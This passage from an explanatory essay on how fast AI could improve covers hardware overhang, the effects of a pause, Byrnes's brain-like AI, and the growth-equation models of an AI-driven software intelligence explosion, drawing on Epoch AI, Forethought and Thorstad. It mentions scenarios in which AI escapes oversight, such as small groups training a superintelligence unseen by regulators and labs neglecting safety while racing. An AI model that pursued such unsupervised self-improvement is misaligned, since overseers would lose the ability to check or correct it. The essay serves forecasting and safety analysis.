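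The same paper also suggests that cause and effect could run the other way. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. If compute had stopped growing in 2012, they might have worked on methods that suit small computers instead, though there is no way to test this directly.

### A better argument about compute

The hardware argument's prediction was roughly right. Carlsmith's best guess is that brain-level computing became affordable in the early 2020s, and AI systems were doing a good share of AI research by 2026. Chalmers's expectation that human-level AI would take more than three decades now looks too cautious, though it could still be right.

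The reasons were partly wrong, however, because the computers that mattered weren't cheap. The compute developers used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, or more than a millionfold in a decade. Moore's law would account for only a factor of 32. Most of the rest came from spending more money and running the chips for longer.

The critics were also right that somebody had to find the program, or at least the method for learning it. If developers had kept the LSTM and the other methods of 2012, they would have needed thousands of times as much compute to get the same results. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a 3,360-fold increase takes nearly six years, and the real delay would have been longer because the LSTM falls further behind as models grow. Developers also needed an enormous amount of human writing to train on, which is missing from the hardware argument.

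The evidence suggests that large amounts of compute and data make some learning methods work much better, but that people still have to discover those methods. It gives no reason to think that a computer as fast as a brain will produce intelligence by itself. It does imply that progress in algorithms could slow if compute stopped growing, as Gundlach and colleagues warn.

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks ideas are becoming the scarce resource again. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects an age of research from 2026. Even then, researchers may need big computers to recognise a good idea. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much smaller in small experiments than at full scale, and some methods might look worse than existing ones until somebody pays for a large test.

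## Hardware overhang: spare computing power when a breakthrough comes

If ideas are the scarce resource and chips keep improving, the world could have plenty of computers for human-level AI long before anyone works out how to build it. The size of this hardware overhang is a ratio:

hardware overhang = compute available / compute needed to run one human-level AI

If the overhang is 1, the first human-level AI takes up every chip its makers can get, but if it is a million, they can start a million copies on the first day, or fewer copies that think faster. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a wiki entry by a research group that studies AI forecasting, says that a large overhang will probably lead to many powerful AI systems as soon as there is one, while with no overhang the first system will be very expensive and such systems will stay rare.

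The ratio also depends on whose computers count. A developer can use its own chips immediately, but it would have to rent, buy or steal anyone else's.

### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

In 2010 Shulman and Sandberg used the overhang to link the date of human-level AI to the speed of what follows. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, gives the argument in roughly these steps:

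1. More hardware makes an AI more effective, because it can run faster, think on a larger scale or exist in more copies.
2. If hardware is the limit, somebody will build the first human-level AI as soon as a project can afford to run one. That will take something like the biggest supercomputer of the day, with little left over for more copies. Any intelligence explosion will then have to wait for more hardware.
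3. If software is the limit, hardware will go on improving after it passes the level that one AI needs. When the missing insight finally comes, there will be enough compute to run many copies at once, and the explosion can be very fast.
4. An early breakthrough should therefore lead to gradual growth at first, and a late one to a sharp jump.

Suppose the price of compute halves every two years, and that in 2030 a project can just afford to run one human-level AI. If the software is ready by then, the project starts with one AI and can afford a second in 2032. If the software isn't ready until 2050, the project can run 2<sup>10</sup> copies, or about 1,000, on the first day with the same budget.

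On this argument, people who expect the software to take a very long time should expect the most abrupt change, though the long wait may make AI less worrying to them. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently predict a change that was both late and smooth.

He thought a sharp change would be dangerous because, after decades of disappointing progress, most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AIs docile, and the leading project would be tempted to neglect safety. He had no easy remedy. Few people will pay for protection against something that looks unlikely, hardly anyone would want to slow the improvement of chips, and if the software problem were easy, somebody would already have solved it.

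However, a late change could still be smooth if the software improved in many small steps, so that weaker systems did useful work on all that hardware for years before one reached human level.

AI developers today seem to have little computing power to spare. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, this should mean a small overhang, but their argument covers only the compute needed to run an AI, and developers now have to train it first.

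### Why training leaves room for many copies

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 10,000 chips, and that one copy could run on about 8. By that estimate, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies at once.

This gap grows with the size of the model. By the same reader's rule of thumb, a model three times as large takes nine times as much computation to train but only three times as much to run. Training requirements grow faster because a larger model needs more data as well as more computation per step. A company that buys nine times as many chips to train the larger model can then run three times as many copies as before.

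So a large overhang can exist even if nobody makes a surprising discovery and every chip is busy until training ends. As a comment on the AI Impacts blog points out, a single training run could produce a level of ability that nobody had before, and anyone with the finished model could then run many copies of it.

### How many researchers one company could run

Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. They divided the number of tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the number that a day of research takes. Their estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million researchers because they assumed a day's work could take anywhere from 50,000 to 5 million tokens. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the low figure would enlarge a company's research staff several hundred times.

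The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which arrived at about 7 million workers in October 2025, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough to generate between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, it looked at how much people were using OpenAI's models and got about 20 trillion. It settled on 19 trillion. The harder question was how many tokens equal a day of human work, and the answer changes the result enormously:

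| Measure of one human worker | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|
| Thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens that GPT-5 needs for eight hours' worth of software tasks, or 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| A brain that does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million combines the first two rows. The brain comparison gives a number about 70 times smaller because it assumes that a human-level AI will need as much computation as a person's brain, while the token counts reflect how much computation models use for work they can already do. Nobody knows which method is more accurate for an AI that could do everything an expert researcher does. But even the lower figure, 100,000, is about ten times the total staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000.

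All the token estimates assume that expert-level AI will need no more compute to run than today's models. That could easily be wrong, because developers have been getting better results by letting models compute for longer before they answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if developers rapidly increase the compute their models use in deployment, the first human-level models will have less impact. If an expert-level AI needed 1,000 times as much compute for each day's work, Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million researchers would fall to 20,000. That would still be a large workforce, but not vastly larger than the human one.

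The workforce might not stay small for long, though. If running costs fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye found, they would drop by a factor of 1,000 in less than three years. The workforce would grow to 20 million over that time instead of appearing at once.

OpenAI would also have to turn away customers to use all of that capacity for research, since Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. But only about 44% of OpenAI's compute was running models, and the rest went to training and experiments. Using all of it to run AI workers would raise their number from 7 million to about 16 million, but AI researchers would then have no chips left for their experiments.

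### Has the overhang already been used up?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also considered a *content overhang*, a stock of human knowledge that no machine has yet absorbed. An AI that reached human level could read the whole internet quickly and become much more capable without any extra chips.

Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, doubted that either kind of overhang would last until AI reached human level. By then, an AI that reads very fast will probably have read most of the internet, and its developers will probably have bought plenty of extra hardware if it is cheap and helpful. Grace added that each overhang can greatly speed up progress only once, so it can't keep progress accelerating.

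She was right about the content, because developers trained language models on much of the internet years before any model could do useful research. Chan and colleagues now expect that after 2028 internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

Hardware is different because chips can be reused. A developer that has filled its data centres with a mediocre model can replace every copy with a better one. How much the research workforce grows depends on how good the old model was. If its copies did as much research as 5 million people and the new ones do as much as 20 million, the workforce grows fourfold. If the old model was no use for research, the workforce grows from a few thousand people to 20 million.

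Some sceptics expect weaker AI to make the jump in capability smaller. They argue that before any AI becomes powerful by exploiting spare hardware, a slightly worse one should come along and exploit the same hardware. Defenders of the overhang reply that this fails if the advance depends on a single insight, because no AI could use the hardware well until the insight arrived, and any AI built after that could.

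So far, the evidence fits the sceptics' view better. AI has taken over research at Anthropic quickly, but it began with small tasks and moved on to larger ones. An expert-level model will probably replace one that was already doing much of the research. A fourfold jump in research labour could still be a serious shock, especially if it happened in a week.

The overhang may also occur more than once. A programmer in Grace's group pointed out that the first working version of a program is usually inefficient, and guessed that engineers could often make it 1,000 times faster. Someone else asked why they wouldn't have done most of that work before the AI reached human level. Recent prices suggest that much of it comes afterwards. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of ability falls about 75-fold a year at first. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI research were fully automated,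 even today's rate of efficiency gains would increase the number of AI researchers 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### Would a pause make the next jump bigger?

People also use "overhang" for a backlog that could build up if governments or companies paused AI development. This backlog is how much bigger the largest training runs could quickly become once the restrictions ended. *Taboo “compute overhang”* warns that the term has no agreed meaning and advises writers to define it whenever they use it.

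Suppose governments ban all progress in AI for five years, while chipmakers keep improving their chips. When the ban ends, developers can train much larger models than they could at the start, and five years of progress might happen in one year. Society would have less time to get used to each new level of ability, and safety researchers would have less time to study it.

Some people conclude that it is safer to build AI quickly, while compute is still scarce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took this view in a 2023 statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought an early arrival of AGI and a slow takeoff would be safest, and that an early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that time during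 the takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can then study the systems that matter. It grants that other safety gains from a later start might outweigh this advantage.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares call racing ahead suicidal in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give several reasons:

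- Gradual progress in hardware doesn't guarantee gradual effects. Human intelligence evolved step by step, but far too quickly for other animals to adapt.
- An AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that let thousands of smarter AIs run in its place.
- If training takes most of the compute, the end of training leaves a large overhang anyway.
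- Nobody knows how to make AI reliably care about what its designers want, and building it sooner doesn't solve that problem.

They also point out that Altman later rushed to build far more computing hardware, which is hard to reconcile with worrying about too much of it. This is better evidence about Altman's motives than about the argument. Their point about training is a stronger objection, because it shows that racing can't remove the overhang that matters most when a breakthrough comes. A race might still avoid adding a backlog to that overhang, so the case for racing depends partly on how big the backlog would be.

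There is little historical evidence of large overhangs. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event halted progress and rapid catch-up followed, but the search found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but it also produced the jet engine. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they didn't quite get back to the old trend.

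There are several possible explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they had to follow strict guidelines when they resumed the following year. Investors and skilled workers may also leave a paused industry and be slow to return. Progress in the technology's main input may slow too if the paused industry was one of that input's biggest buyers.

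A reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that AI might be an exception. Most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, but AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. How much cheaper is open to dispute. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argued that chip companies had grown by selling graphics cards for video games, and that people would keep using existing AI models even if nobody could train larger ones. The second point is strong, because a great many chips now run models for customers. But AI companies have since become such large buyers of chips that a long ban would probably slow chip development too.

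The effect of a pause also depends on what it bans. A ban on all AI research would leave only the hardware to improve, while a ban on the largest training runs would let researchers keep improving algorithms with smaller ones. Even then, developers might not catch up fully once the ban ended. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a training run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations would go better if its developers had done one of 10<sup>27</sup> the year before. It suggests raising a limit gradually, rather than ending it all at once, so that any backlog is released slowly.

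A backlog could also make a pause less useful without making it harmful. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* says that people often don't specify which of these they mean. If five years of progress arrived in the year after a five-year pause, the systems due early in the pause would come almost five years late, but those due at its end only about one year late. The world would still gain some time to prepare, though it would spend most of that time with weaker systems.

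### Byrnes's "brain in a box in a basement"

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects a much larger overhang than any of these estimates. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, and that somebody will eventually discover a very different kind of AI that needs far less compute. He cites the human brain as evidence that this is possible. Its basic design is simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people with that design invented farming, science and rockets.

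Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run such an AI at human speed, and even train it from scratch. In that case, the world already has enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. One card would take 30 years to do 30 years of learning at human speed, but about 800 cards could do it in two weeks if the work could be divided perfectly. The same cards could then run 800 copies. A small company could afford that many cards, and Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once they knew the method. Governments that watched only the giant data centres would miss most of these groups.

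He also thinks there would be very little warning, because the new kind of AI would look irrelevant until shortly before it became superintelligent. In his view, going from one to the other might take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years, and might even happen in a single training run.

The sceptics' point about weaker AI also applies here. More copies, faster chips and larger models could help an early, flawed version, so they expect developers to have used those advantages before the AI reached human level. Byrnes replies that this can't be true of every advantage. For progress to be slow, something has to hold back an already impressive AI even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that would be. He compares the new AI to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human player takes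 a lot of work, but getting it well beyond that level takes little more. Language models got a head start by imitating human writing, and he expects them to have trouble going far beyond it.

Events in 2026 are evidence against part of this argument. OpenAI's model solved mathematical problems that no person had solved, so systems that began by imitating human knowledge can go beyond it. Language models also now do a substantial share of AI research with little supervision, whereas Byrnes expected them to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines. If a far more efficient kind of AI exists, today's systems might well help to find it.

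None of that shows whether it exists. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* noted that several newer model designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, and took this as evidence that most of the gains come from scale. Another replied that the designs might all share the same limitation. A third pointed out that neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's method without finding it.

Cheap compute makes the search easier. One reader estimated that a training run with as much computation as a human lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. At that price, many more groups will be able to try. The reader thought this alone justified no more than about a 25% chance of success within ten years.

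## The feedback loop in which AI improves AI software

Nobody has found the far more efficient kind of AI that Byrnes expects, but an intelligence explosion may not need it. Today's kind of AI might set one off by improving its own software, if each round of improvement came faster than the last. Researchers study this possibility with an equation from economists' work on human innovation.

### The growth equation

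Chan and colleagues use this form of the equation:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

- A is software quality. If this year's algorithms need a third as much compute as last year's to get the same result, A has tripled.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises over time (t).
- E is effective research labour, the work of people and AI systems together.
- λ (lambda) shows how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast.
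- β (beta) shows how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, then each time software quality doubles, the same researchers can achieve only half the percentage growth they managed before.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = E<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

More labour raises the growth rate, and past success lowers it. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If a software improvement halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. So E = kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes:

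growth rate = c × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

Here c is another constant, equal to k<sup>λ</sup>. Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, growth speeds up as software improves. When r is exactly 1, software improves by the same percentage each year, and when r is below 1, it improves by a smaller percentage each year.

The step from A to E is less certain if software progress produces smarter AI instead of cheaper AI. Chan and colleagues assume smarter systems are worth proportionally more researchers, but call this assumption "potentially questionable".

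### Ten times faster in 17 months

In a worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes growth 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to halve the compute needed for training.

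| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time so far | Software quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2 times |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 7.9 months | 4 times |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months | 32 times |
| 9th | 2 weeks | 17 months | 512 times |
| 20th | 18 hours | 18.7 months | 1 million times |

After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that would take a year at the starting pace takes about five weeks.

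The doubling times never add up to more than 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. At that point the equation gives infinitely good software, which is impossible, so it must fail before then. Solomonoff's equations failed in the same way. Software has physical limits, and r must fall below 1 as software gets close to them. Some research also has to happen in sequence, however many researchers there are. The early doublings are easier to believe, and after five of them progress would be nearly four times as fast as today.

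The example may also start too slowly. It begins at today's pace and leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers start work.

But the result depends heavily on the two exponents. If λ were 0.9 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.89. Each doubling would take 8% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take 56 months instead of 17. By then software would be improving at half its original pace, but it would be 512 times better than at the start, so AI could improve a great deal even without an explosion.

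### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. If software quality and research labour have both grown at steady rates, their effects on software's growth rate, E<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>, must have cancelled out, and r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour. For example, if software quality doubled twice while the number of researchers doubled once, r would be 2.

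Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and used earlier estimates of how fast each field's algorithms had improved. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The interval is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. These last two intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

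Counting a field's papers misses a lot of the research effort that contributes to its progress. For example, language models use a technique called residual connections, which came largely from work on computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves out that work. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for software in each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

Another estimate of r uses data from OpenAI. Since late 2022, the company's spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute made up two thirds of research spending, the two together grew about 3.2-fold a year. The software efficiency of language models grew about 3-fold a year. These figures put r at about 0.96, just below the threshold. The method leaves out research by other companies and universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's,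 so counting it would raise r.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that software and research inputs both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. But it also lists an estimate that software improves tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, r would be 2.1.

### An exponent that looks too high

Chan and colleagues' value of λ is 1.40, but economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Doubling the number of researchers shouldn't more than double the pace of research, because some of them will have the same idea or wait for the same result. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 in earlier work unrealistic. They explain that the data are too poor to estimate each exponent precisely, but hope that the ratio between the exponents is more reliable.

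If the estimate of r is right, a lower λ would delay the explosion without preventing it. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, β is 0.72 and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.6, it takes about 37 months. The 17-month figure may therefore be wrong even if progress does accelerate.

### How growing compute could have inflated the estimates

The data also come from a time when compute was growing very quickly. That growth made software improvements such as the transformer more valuable, and each increase in compute gave researchers new easy improvements to find. With fixed compute, r would therefore be lower than in the past.

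Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, tries to measure this effect. Epoch AI had estimated that the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled every 9 months. OpenAI measured how much compute it took to reach a fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months. If the slower figure applies when hardware is fixed, r should be 9/16 as large, which would reduce even the 1.89 for language models to 1.06.

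Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better ways for a model to use tools. They also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run it, and nobody knows whether r is the same for both.

### Whether AI researchers would run short of experiments

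The basic equation also treats labour as the only input. But AI researchers need compute to run experiments, and in a software-only loop the amount of compute stays fixed. A million extra researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for compute.

In what economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. Neither can fully replace the other, but more of either always increases research effort. If compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by only 2<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 1.26. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would cut r to a third of its value. All their estimates of r would then be below 1, including 0.63 for language models.

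Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. If it is above 1, researchers can eventually make up for having few chips, such as by choosing experiments more carefully, and r > 1 is enough for an explosion. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and an explosion is possible only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Progress could then keep accelerating even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

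Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. During that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company responds to a 1% fall in the relative price of compute by using more than 1% more compute per employee, the elasticity of substitution is above 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which suggests that labour can easily replace compute.

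They then assumed that researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best existing ones. As those models grew, such experiments became more expensive even though each operation became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

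Better algorithms don't necessarily let a company run more of the experiments it needs. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments a year at the size of its best model. A new algorithm makes each operation twice as useful, but the company uses it to train a better model. An experiment that matches the new model takes as much compute as before, so the company can still run only 100 a year.

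*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a Forethought paper by Eth and Davidson, is more optimistic. It argues that algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, and could continue to. Greater efficiency would help if researchers could learn enough from models of a fixed size. It would also help if AI got steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. A one-off improvement in prediction would allow more experiments but wouldn't remove the ceiling.

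Josephson (2025) describes evidence for the pessimistic side in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* He and his colleagues found that the algorithms that help most at large scale also tend to need the most compute to discover and test.

Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the matter. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which only 10% of research and development compute went into final training runs. The optimistic result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the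 threshold.

The pessimistic result is hard to reconcile with the history of software. If the number of full-size experiments had stayed constant, and extra labour were useless without more of them, software progress should have slowed as improvements got harder to find, but it appears to have been fairly steady. Either the companies were running more full-size experiments than Whitfill and Wu assumed, or researchers found ways to learn more from each one.

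A ceiling on the speed of software progress can be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculated that with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Progress could not accelerate forever, but for a while a year's worth might take less than two weeks.

### More copies and better copies

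In the basic equation, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates *efficiency*, how much work AI can do with a given amount of compute, from *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

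Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for an explosion to occur. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the same number of automated researchers has to cover them all.

Tadepalli calculates one version of r for efficiency and another for capability. The compute needed to run AI at a given level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. In logarithms these are growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so r for efficiency is their ratio, 1.07. For capability, r is 3.45, an estimate based on the growing length of tasks AI can finish. With Tadepalli's numbers, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work that people still do.

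Both estimates are above 1, but their 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with values drawn from the plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion. For one thing, the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it doesn't address Whitfill and Wu's objection.

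Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of runs. The rate of efficiency progress also accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other factor in the model. No explosions occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but they occurred in 85% of runs in the fastest fifth. Better data from AI companies on this rate would therefore narrow the range a good deal.

The loop could also become self-sustaining before AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how much AI would have to help. With r equal to 1, each doubling of software quality would have to make research about twice as productive. The paper measures capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, on which doubling software quality is worth about 4.5 points, so each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation from reported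 gains gives about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. At that rate, a doubling of software quality makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, so the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though the effect has been growing.

Even a self-sustaining loop might produce only a brief spurt of progress. Suppose that training a model involves two kinds of computation, each using half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if it reduced that half to nothing, training would be only twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a low limit. If a program already gets 50% of a chip's theoretical performance, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Such a spurt could look like the start of an explosion until the easy gains ran out.

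### How large an explosion might be

Forethought's forecast starts with AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies research labour by 900. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times as fast, with a middle value of 8. The gain is much smaller than 900 because compute for experiments stays fixed and the copies partly duplicate one another's work.

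They then ask whether progress would keep accelerating. They begin with an estimate of r based on computer vision and adjust it several times:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI smarter as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger computers to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
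| Improvements get harder to find before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are little more than informed guesses, and any of them could move the result across the threshold. For example, fixed compute for experiments lowers r by only a quarter in Davidson and Houlden's estimate, but by two thirds in Ho and Whitfill's calculation. Davidson and Houlden give a smaller reduction because growing compute never allowed more experiments on the largest models, since the models grew too. With the larger reduction, their final estimate would be well below 1. They allow for values of r from 0.4 to 3.6.

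Davidson and Houlden also estimate how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They guess that the first fully automated AI research system will need 100 to 1 million times as much compute to train as a human brain uses in learning. Human learning also leaves room for improvement, because people spend little of their time studying AI and don't live long enough to learn everything their brains could hold. Altogether, they think training could become between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> times as efficient. In their model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit.

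Running the model with many combinations of values gave these chances:

| Amount of progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year's worth of progress here means the progress AI developers have recently made in a year through better software and more compute combined. Software accounts for about half of that, so three years' worth of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software improvements.

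In the middle case, most of the speed comes from the initial jump in the pace of research when AI first takes it over. With r at 1.2 and Davidson and Houlden's middle value for the usefulness of extra labour, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, compared with 76% in Chan and colleagues' example. By the time software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, r has fallen to 1 and progress starts to slow. The initial jump will be smaller if weaker AI has already found many of the easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden tested a version with a gradual build-up and got broadly similar results.

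They think that making thirty years' worth of progress in one year would require a fundamentally new approach to AI. They stress that the model is rough and that nobody should trust the exact numbers.

### Thorstad's case against accelerating growth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks that people who predict an intelligence explosion haven't justified their assumptions about growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he accepts for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence. But he doubts that their intelligence would then grow faster and faster until they were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs correspondingly strong evidence.

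Growth that speeds up often slows down later. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that the trend would lead to an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed instead. The equation for AI software could fail in the same way, because it also reaches infinity at a definite date when r is above 1.

Thorstad expects AI progress to slow because good ideas get harder to find. Keeping computer chips improving at the same rate took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that using AI researchers wouldn't change this, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself. He also points to bottlenecks, such as parts of an algorithm that nobody can speed up, and to physical limits on energy and materials.

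The β term in the growth equation already accounts for the difficulty of finding ideas, and Thorstad acknowledges that some models on the other side allow for it. The chip industry overcame that difficulty by hiring more people. In the software loop, each improvement adds to the workforce without hiring, so diminishing returns stop the acceleration only if they push r below 1. Thorstad doesn't estimate r. His argument is stronger over a long period, since r can start above 1 and fall later, as it does in Forethought's model.

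He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in compute have brought only linear gains in performance.

That comparison depends on the scale. In chess, gaining 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a given opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in that ratio. More importantly, the software loop can work without smarter AI researchers, because a company's research labour also grows if software improvements let it run twice as many of them. But Tadepalli's objection then applies, because many copies of a weak researcher may never do the work of a strong one.

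Thorstad's criticism of two earlier arguments is harder to answer. Chalmers had proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who wouldn't have invented anything like it. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement.

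Bostrom described the speed of progress as the design effort applied to AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. In one of his examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity after 18 months. He gave several reasons why improvement might be easy. For instance, engineers could quickly simplify the first brain emulation or train an AI on a larger library. Thorstad finds some of these reasons plausible, but notes that they would bring a limited number of quick gains, not a long period of acceleration.

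The more recent forecasts are also much more modest than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks. Three years' worth of progress in one year would be equivalent to roughly a thousandfold increase in the compute used to develop AI. The industry has already achieved an increase of that size over several years, so the forecast requires similar progress in less time, from better software alone.

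## What makes a takeoff sudden and not merely fast

Three years' worth of AI progress in one year would be fast, but it wouldn't necessarily be sudden. People who talk about a sudden takeoff often mean several things at once:

- The takeoff is short, lasting perhaps days or months.
- Progress jumps off its previous trend, so anyone who extended last year's graph would be badly wrong.
- People get little warning, because the signs are missing, hidden or misread.

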